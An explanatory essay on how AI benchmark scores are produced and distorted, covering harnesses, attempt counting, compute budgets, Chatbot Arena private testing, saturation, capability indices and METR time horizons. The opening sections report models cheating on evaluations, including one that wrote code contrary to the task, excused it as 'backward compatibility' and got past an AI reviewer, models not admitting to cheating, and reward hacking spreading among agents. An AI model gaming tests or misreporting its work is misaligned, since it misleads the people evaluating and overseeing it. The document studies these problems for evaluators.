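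A lab can also read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did during its attempts. This can reveal a kind of cheating that nobody thought to test for, but it takes a long time. In one study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. Reading them at half an hour each would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. CAISI decided it could not review every transcript by hand and used language models to search for suspicious ones. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends giving these models the intended solution, making them oversensitive at first, and having people check what they flag.

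AI reviewers still miss a lot on complicated tasks. Those that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench ones. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had written code that did the opposite of what the task asked and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the excuse. Misses like this could change the lab's choice between models A and B. If a reviewer catches a fraction $d$ of the cheating and the lab removes those passes, the corrected scores are

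$$A: 70 - 2d \qquad\qquad B: 74 - 10d.$$

A and B are tied at $d = 0.5$, so a reviewer that catches 42% of the cheating would leave B in the lead, and one that catches 65% would put A ahead. Asking the models is no substitute for a reviewer, because AISI found that they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

CAISI suggests that if rule-breaking is common, the scoring system should automatically fail runs that break the rules. This is fair only if the model knew the rules, and CAISI found that some of its own instructions had never told models not to look up the answers. A lab that applies the rule strictly may also publish lower scores than its competitors. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, doubts that companies will accept this, because they treat benchmarks as marketing.

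Marking a cheat as a failure may not stop it from spreading if agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six frontier models and found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A lab that tests teams of agents would therefore have to remove cheats from the work the agents share as well as from the score.

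How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a benchmark result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheated runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data on several of the informative long tasks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

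A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Suppose model A solved 68% of tasks honestly and cheated on another 2%, while model B solved 64% honestly and cheated on another 10%. If each could have honestly solved a fraction $q$ of the tasks it cheated on, A would be capable of $68 + 2q$ percent of the tasks and B of $64 + 10q$ percent, so B would be more capable if $q$ were above one half. The lab should still prefer A if it wants a model that does the work its users ask for. But if it is assessing whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, counting every cheated run as a failure could make B look safer than it is.

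## How test conditions and selective reporting change a score

Even when a model does every task honestly, its score depends on the conditions of the test. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the charts in labs' announcements, treats a score as a function of the model, its settings (such as how long it may reason before answering), the harness, and the scoring method (such as how many attempts count). The guide's author bets that small changes to each of these conditions would completely rearrange the top five models on most benchmarks.

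### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. A model sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

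*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Each game takes many moves, which the harness requests one after another. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to shorten them, a process called compaction.

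The two figures measure different things, as ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness tests how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface. The adapted harness tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The 100% score is more relevant to a customer who plans to use those features.

The standard harness doesn't affect every model equally, because a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.7% and Astra at 100%. The table doesn't label the harness, though Fable's higher score presumably comes from an adapted one. If so, the choice of harness determines which of the two models is ahead.

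*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the staff's surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. They wondered whether two-dimensional puzzle games were unusually hard for their models. A lab that accepted this explanation might have spent months building puzzle games for RL. OpenAI's staff instead read Sol's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. On the public games, retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

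A more elaborate harness had a much larger effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, Sol scored 95% on the same public games, with the same parameters as when it scored 13%.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses made specially for the benchmark. This rule is sensible for a public ranking, and it probably excludes the harness that gave Sol 95%. That result may still be the most useful of the three for OpenAI's own researchers, because it suggests that Sol could already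 reason well enough to play the games and mainly lacked a good way to organise what it had learned.

### One attempt, the best of several, or a vote

A score also depends on how many times the model may try each task. Suppose that it passes a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Single-attempt scoring gives it an expected score of $p$. Best-of-$k$ scoring, which labs often write as pass@k, counts the task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

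$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

In majority-vote scoring, the model makes $k$ attempts and submits the answer that it reached most often. If there are only two possible answers and $k$ is odd, the chance of submitting the right one is

$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

| Chance of success on one attempt | Best of 5 | Majority vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |

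If a model solves a task half the time, best-of-5 scoring, which counts the task as solved when any of five attempts is correct, raises its expected score from 50% to 97%. A majority vote over the five attempts leaves the score at 50% if the task has only two possible answers, because the wrong answer is as likely to win as the right one. Voting helps if the model makes a different mistake each time. The right answer then wins whenever it appears at least twice, and the chance of success rises to 84% if ties are broken at random.

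Best-of-5 scoring is realistic only if the user can recognise a correct attempt. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the strategy is practical where answers are easy to check. A programmer with thorough tests can run a model five times and keep the version that passes. A patient who receives five different diagnoses has no such test, so the 97% means little to them. Majority-vote scoring needs no checker, so a user can get the same result as the benchmark by paying for five attempts.

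*Understanding AI Benchmarks* warns that labs may allow different numbers of attempts per task ($k$) on the same benchmark. If two companies had identical models that solved every task half the time, and one reported a single attempt while the other reported the best of five, the second model would score 47 points higher.

Repeated attempts are sometimes harder to notice. For Sol's 95% result, Zeng and colleagues took every game on which the model had scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. They disclose this rule, but a worse second run could not lower the result, so the 95% is partly a best-of-two score on the hardest games.

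### Scores that rise with spending

Models can use more test-time compute, the computation allowed for a task, by making more attempts, reasoning for longer or working in teams. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that this makes single-number benchmarks misleading. If a model's results keep rising with computation, its score mostly reflects how much computation the tester allowed. Brown proposes plotting performance against computation instead.

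An invented example shows why the curve matters. Suppose that two models' scores depend on $c$, the dollars spent per task, in the following way:

$$S_A = 60 + 5\log_{10}c \qquad\qquad S_B = 50 + 15\log_{10}c.$$

At $1 per task, A leads B by 60% to 50%. They tie at $10, and at $100 B leads by 80% to 70%. A lab that tests both only at $1 will choose A, which is right for a cheap chatbot but wrong for a research assistant on which customers will spend $100 per task. The lab will also underestimate what B could do for a well-funded attacker. Brown therefore wants labs to account for realistic high spending in their frameworks for tracking dangerous abilities.

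METR (2026) takes a similar but more qualified view, arguing that comparing models at one fixed level of spending works for most purposes if their scores level off early, but is less useful if they don't. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising spending limits changes both how capable models look and how fast the frontier seems to advance. A lab that forecasts progress from scores at an old spending limit could therefore misjudge both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

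On many tasks, extra spending brings smaller and smaller returns. Model B gains 15 points each time its budget grows tenfold. Forethought describes a similar pattern in experiments with repeated attempts, where each further percentage point became exponentially more expensive between scores of about 20% and 80%. A company could advertise a higher score by spending more. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr suggests raising a model's budget until its performance levels off or until it costs more than a human would for the same task. The second limit is useful for ordinary work, because few customers would pay more for a model than for a human.

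The horizontal axis should show what the tester actually spent, since a higher reasoning setting does not always cost more. ARC Prize ran the September version of GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings on each harness. With the standard harness, the model scored 62.7% at the highest setting, at a cost of $26,098, and 35.2% with reasoning turned off, at a cost of $49,791. Astra probably needed so many fewer moves at the highest setting that the total cost fell despite the extra reasoning on each move.

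ARC Prize's 12 runs cost about $360,000, for one model on one benchmark. A lab cannot draw such a curve for every training run. Outside testers can also run short of time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window allowed only one reasoning setting for that model on ARC-AGI-3. Testing at two or three budgets, including one close to what customers spend, would still be enough to reveal a crossing like the one between models A and B.

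### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A company can also measure many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from pairwise contests. On the usual scale, if models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A wins a vote is

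$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions in private without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main site. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

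If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest scorer would owe its lead entirely to luck. For independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's expected error, in standard errors, is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 27\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,dx \approx 2.0,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one draw falls below $x$.

Singh and colleagues measured this kind of luck by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If these were 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of head-to-head votes, but it could move a model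 up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality. Their simulations are harder to rely on because the paper reports conflicting results. In one place, testing ten versions gains about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 gains about 50.

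LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed the study. It replied that any company could submit versions for testing, that it published scores only for models that companies had released, and that the simulations wrongly treated the best version's advantage as an illusion. The last point is partly right. If the versions' true levels varied as much as their luck, the best of 27 would score about 30 points above the average, and half of that lead would reflect a real difference in quality. Labs should use tests to choose better versions. But the other 15 points would still be luck, and a company that submitted only one version would not get them.

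Rescoring the chosen version using only votes cast after the choice would remove this luck. Singh and colleagues instead recommend that the site publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Publishing every score would not make the best one more accurate, but readers could see how many others it had beaten.

Private versions also give companies data, because a company that runs its own models for the site sees every request visitors send to them. Models that appear in more contests receive more requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the contests, compared with a high of 3.3% for the startup Reka.

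To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training brought only limited benefits on other tasks. The experiment shows that a company could rise substantially on the leaderboard by training on Arena data, but not that OpenAI or Google did so with theirs.

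### Llama 4 and FrontierMath

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank, and people could only download a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta said that it experiments with many custom versions, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on the Arena. It denied training on test questions. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also updated its policies to make results fairer and easier to reproduce.

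Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has since said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026). This can produce a set of scores that no single model has. If one version scores 80% on coding and 60% on conversation, and another scores the reverse, a company can advertise 80% on both. A rival may then try to reach both scores with one model, which neither version did.

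FrontierMath raised a different concern, about who could see the test. In December 2024, OpenAI used the benchmark to advertise its model o3. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but it and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until o3's announcement. Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the problems. In their view, such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

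Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. It confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but said it was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI's staff had publicly described FrontierMath as strongly held out, meaning it was kept out of training. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, so Branford and Kraft's verdict goes too far. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had kept the agreement. Even a lab that never trains on a test can use the problems to choose between versions of a model. A score on problems that OpenAI had never seen would have been much better evidence.

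### When publicity misleads the lab

Labs read each other's announcements, so a number written for customers can easily become a research target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which came from the adapted harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. But a rival that saw only the announcement, and whose own model scored 60% on the standard harness, would have thought itself 40 points behind when the gap on that harness was about three points. It might have moved researchers from other work to close a gap that came mostly from the software around the model.

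Readers of ARC Prize's *Results* table could make the same mistake about progress. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September in a single column, but the GPT-6 score comes from a new harness. On the standard harness, which was used for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but anyone who used the column to estimate how much better the new model's training was would also be counting the effect of the new harness.

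Two scores can come from tests that differ in more than one way. The Decoder presented OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol as beating the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the models had used different harnesses and played different games. Sol had played the public games, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on a set that it does not publish. With the official harness, Sol had earlier scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, so the public games were probably easier. Neither company could tell from the 38.3% and 30.2% scores which model was better at the games. To find out, a lab would need to run both models on the same games, with a comparable budget and with memory features that suit each model.

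Pressure to top a leaderboard can also distort a lab's record of its own progress. Suppose a team at a lab tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true Chatbot Arena score of 1,200, and publishes the highest measured score, 1,221. A year later, another team there builds a model with a true score of 1,215 and tests it once, with a standard error of 11 points. The new model has about a 70% chance of scoring below the published figure. Managers may conclude that the new training methods have failed, and the team has a strong incentive to test 26 more versions before reporting a result. Retesting the old model once, under the same conditions as the new one, would give them a fair comparison.

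## Why tests stop registering progress, and how many tests are joined into one scale

If an old model and a new one both get nearly everything right on a test, retesting them under identical conditions reveals little about which is better. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Many benchmarks now reach this point within a year or two.

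Benchmark scores can rise quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8% on the full set when the test was introduced (Phan et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable could use tools, so some of the rise may come from the test conditions. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 81.2% on its standard harness in November. Epoch AI's October newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

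### From near zero to the ceiling

Scores do not rise evenly as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the pattern with a logistic curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha$ sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, one more unit of ability raises that score to 73%, but the same gain raises a score of 95% to only 98%.

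Suppose that a lab's models improve by exactly one unit a year, starting four units below a benchmark's difficulty:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Someone who saw only the scores would think that progress was slow at first, then took off, then stalled.

Chance makes the top of the curve harder still to read. Dividing the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions by the steepness of the curve, $\alpha p(1-p)$, gives the error in ability:

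$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

On 198 questions with a slope of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.14 units for a model that scores 50%, 0.33 units at 95% and 0.71 units at 99%. Measuring ability as precisely at 99% as at 50% would take about 25 times as many questions.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, drawn largely from developers' own reports and from widely cited papers. For each one they compared the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, using the index

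$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right),$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the whole gap. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on how the researchers estimate the error. To keep the largest tests from dominating, they treat a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$ questions. If the best model scored 95.5% on GPQA Diamond and the fifth best 93.5%, the index would be 0.95 under this rule, but 0.47 if all 198 questions counted. When the researchers tried counting every question, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many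 are saturated.

Some of its other findings are also weaker than they appear. Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this, since more questions mean a smaller error. The saturated share was 43% among benchmarks up to two years old and 55% among those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference either, though only four benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts lasted better than others of similar age. The paper cites ARC-AGI as an example, but scores on even its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize.

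A high index can also mean that all the best models are stuck at the same low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. A new training method may end it. Saturation is also not always bad, because models may have mastered what the test measures.

### How overlapping tests are joined

Each benchmark covers only part of the range between weak and strong models, so measuring progress over several years requires several benchmarks. Epoch AI combines them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. An invented example with two tests, both with a slope of 1, shows how this works.

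| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 5% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the curve puts the old model's ability at −1 and the middle model's at 2. The middle model scores 5% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is about 3 units above the model's ability, at 5. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 5. It is 6 units ahead of the old model, though they never took the same test.

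The result depends on the middle model's weakest score. If it had scored 2% on the hard test instead of 5%, the hard test's difficulty would be 6 and the new model would be 7 units ahead. Real data contain many more overlaps, which reduces such errors. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their software adjusts every ability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the reported ones. Epoch AI now includes 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

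The links between tests are weakest for the leading models, where labs most want precision. Few models do well on the newest and hardest tests, so Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult those tests are. Older tests help little because the leading models have saturated them. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's index gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 (with an interval of roughly 152 to 158) and GPT-5.2 a score of 152 (roughly 149 to 157), so the index could not reliably rank them.

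### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI later reported a 90% acceleration at the same date, and noted that growth in METR's time horizon, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, had also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations occurred around the time that labs introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem before answering, and increased their use of RL.

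If the speed-up is real, a lab has good reason to invest more in these methods. The statistical evidence is suggestive but not strong. The ratio of the two rates was 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues set for detecting an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that a change in the tests could have produced the bend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They separate models more sharply than older benchmarks, and they test what reasoning models are good at. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short software tasks to longer ones, and its trend bends at about the same place. Agreement between the two measures would then be weaker confirmation than it seems, because both could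 have the same fault.

Lewis considers this explanation consistent with the data but far from conclusive. Some of his better evidence comes from WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply and shows no acceleration. Reasoning models clearly outperformed their predecessors on many tests, but it is uncertain whether the yearly rate of improvement nearly doubled.

### What the units mean

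Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. On the published index, GPT-5 scores 150. Neither number means anything alone, and a score of 150 does not make GPT-5 15% better than a model that scores 130.

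Lewis argues that even differences between scores have no natural meaning. The index assumes that the curve has the same shape on every benchmark, apart from its position and slope. Under this assumption, a rise from 27% to 50% represents as much progress as a rise from 73% to 88% on the same test. Nothing about the abilities requires this, and other S-shaped curves can fit the data just as well. Without the assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models. Similarly, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but the scores don't show that the first pupil is 50% better.

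A single number also hides uneven abilities. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a separate index for each field. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall score would mislead a lab deciding which rival's coding methods to study. How much each field counts in the overall score also depends on which tests people happen to have built. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

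Finally, the index has the same faults as its tests. Its makers correct for guessing and for known error rates, but they cannot correct for contamination that nobody has measured. Some scores come from the models' developers. The index also takes each model's best result on each benchmark across different settings, such as how much the model reasons, so a model's score may be based on a set of results that no single setting produces.

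Ho and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems but argue that the index is still useful. One number predicts the underlying scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. People can interpret a difference in the index by comparing it with models they know. For example, o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Users who distrust some of the tests can also refit the index without them. According to Lewis, Epoch AI goes further in its FAQ and defends the scale as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is.

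The good fit supports a general ranking, but not the claim that equal steps on the scale are equal improvements. Epoch AI reported in its October newsletter that the best open-weight model scores about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Stretching parts of the scale would not change that lag, because it depends only on the ranking. A lab can therefore use the index to estimate how many months it is behind a rival, but should be much more careful about using it to decide whether its latest advance was bigger than the one before.

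### Human working time as a scale

METR's time horizon has a unit that everyone understands. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed and fits a curve to a model's results. If $t$ is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

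$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and $\beta = 1$, it is one hour. This is the same logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

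A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, which is usually much shorter. The model's chance of passing also isn't 50% on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

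The scale saturates too, because METR can find a model's upper limit only with tasks the model fails. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used until late 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. But in METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

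Human time is a natural unit for task length, but equal multiples of it don't add equal difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

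The hours also depend on whom METR times. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers did some tasks from the organisation's codebase about ten times faster than the people it had hired. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. For now, the trend is more reliable than any model's horizon in hours.

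Lewis's objection about units also applies here. He cites time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Ho and colleagues found that one unit of their index corresponds to roughly a fortyfold increase in time horizon, so steady growth on the index means exponential growth in time horizon. The measurements cannot show which scale describes AI progress better.

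### Are benchmarks finished?

Harder tests cost more to build and may not last long. In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, the host put the case for pessimism to two of the institute's benchmark builders, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski. He said that most benchmarks now last only months and that some cost millions of dollars. A team might spend six months building one and find that models had already saturated it.

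Adamczewski had come close to this with MirrorCode, which asks a model to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. The model may run the original but not see its code. He had expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before its release. One was a program of about 16,000 lines that, by his rough guess, would take an experienced engineer several weeks to rewrite without AI. Programs of around 100,000 lines were still too hard when they recorded the podcast.

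Adamczewski and Burnham both still see value in benchmarks. Adamczewski expects them to cover a smaller share of what people want to know, but to become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. He said that if every other benchmark were saturated, the only team with an unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. He also guesses that AI lets him build benchmarks twice as fast. Burnham was more optimistic and spoke of a "golden age of benchmarking", because tests can reveal more about capable models. His favourite precedent is GPQA, which took a lot of expert time to build and, in his view, lasted about two years. He recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest of a benchmark.

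Burnham also argues that a benchmark can be useful even if models score 100% on the day it comes out, since people then know that models can do those tasks. This helps someone who wants to know what AI can do, but it is less help to a lab choosing between two training runs, because a test that both runs pass completely cannot show which is better. Such a lab needs a steady supply of tests that its models partly fail. It can afford to pay for them, but people would have to judge the results of some of the long, open-ended work that Burnham wants to test next. He accepts that this would make it harder to test each new model straight away.

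### How saturation affects a lab's choices

A lab that judges projects by how far they move a score will tend to favour abilities on which its models score near the middle of the test's range. Suppose one project improves a model's coding by half a unit and another improves its puzzle solving by the same amount. The model starts at 95% on the coding test and 50% on the puzzle test, and each test has 198 questions and a slope of 1. The coding score rises by about 2 points, roughly one standard error of the difference between two independent scores. The puzzle score rises by 12 points, about two and a half standard errors. The puzzle project therefore looks six times as productive, and the coding gain could be mistaken for noise.

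This could lead the lab to choose the wrong goal even if both tests were sound. Its users might care far more about coding, and the last few errors might be the ones that stop them from trusting the model with important work. Scores also rise slowly at the bottom of the range. A model five units below a test's difficulty scores 0.7%, and a full unit of improvement raises this only to 1.8%, so work on the hardest abilities can look fruitless for a long time.

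Some tests can leave much less room than others for top models' scores to differ. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the five best coding models up to March 2026 were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. A lab with only these two tests could easily have concluded that coding methods no longer mattered much, even though the coding scores were close partly because of faulty tasks.

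Outsiders cannot easily tell how often labs choose work this way. Burnham assumes labs have large private test suites, which would make a saturated public benchmark matter less to them. He also wants Epoch AI's chess puzzles to stay fairly obscure so that labs do not focus on them the way he thinks they did, to some extent, on ARC-AGI.

A lab can reduce the bias by converting gains into units of ability before comparing projects. In the example, both projects would then show an estimated gain of half a unit, with a wider margin of error for coding. To make that margin as narrow as the puzzle test's, the lab would need between six and seven times as many coding questions, or harder ones. Harder questions are usually the better choice, but they are easiest to add in fields where a program can check the answer. If the lab replaces its saturated tests only in those fields, it can track progress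 there but will have little idea whether anything else is improving.

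## How far benchmark gains carry over to real work

Benchmark scores are easiest to compare with real work in coding. Open-source projects have maintainers who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project's code. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified replace that decision with automatic tests. Researchers can therefore check whether maintainers would have merged the changes that passed the tests, as METR has done twice.

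### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

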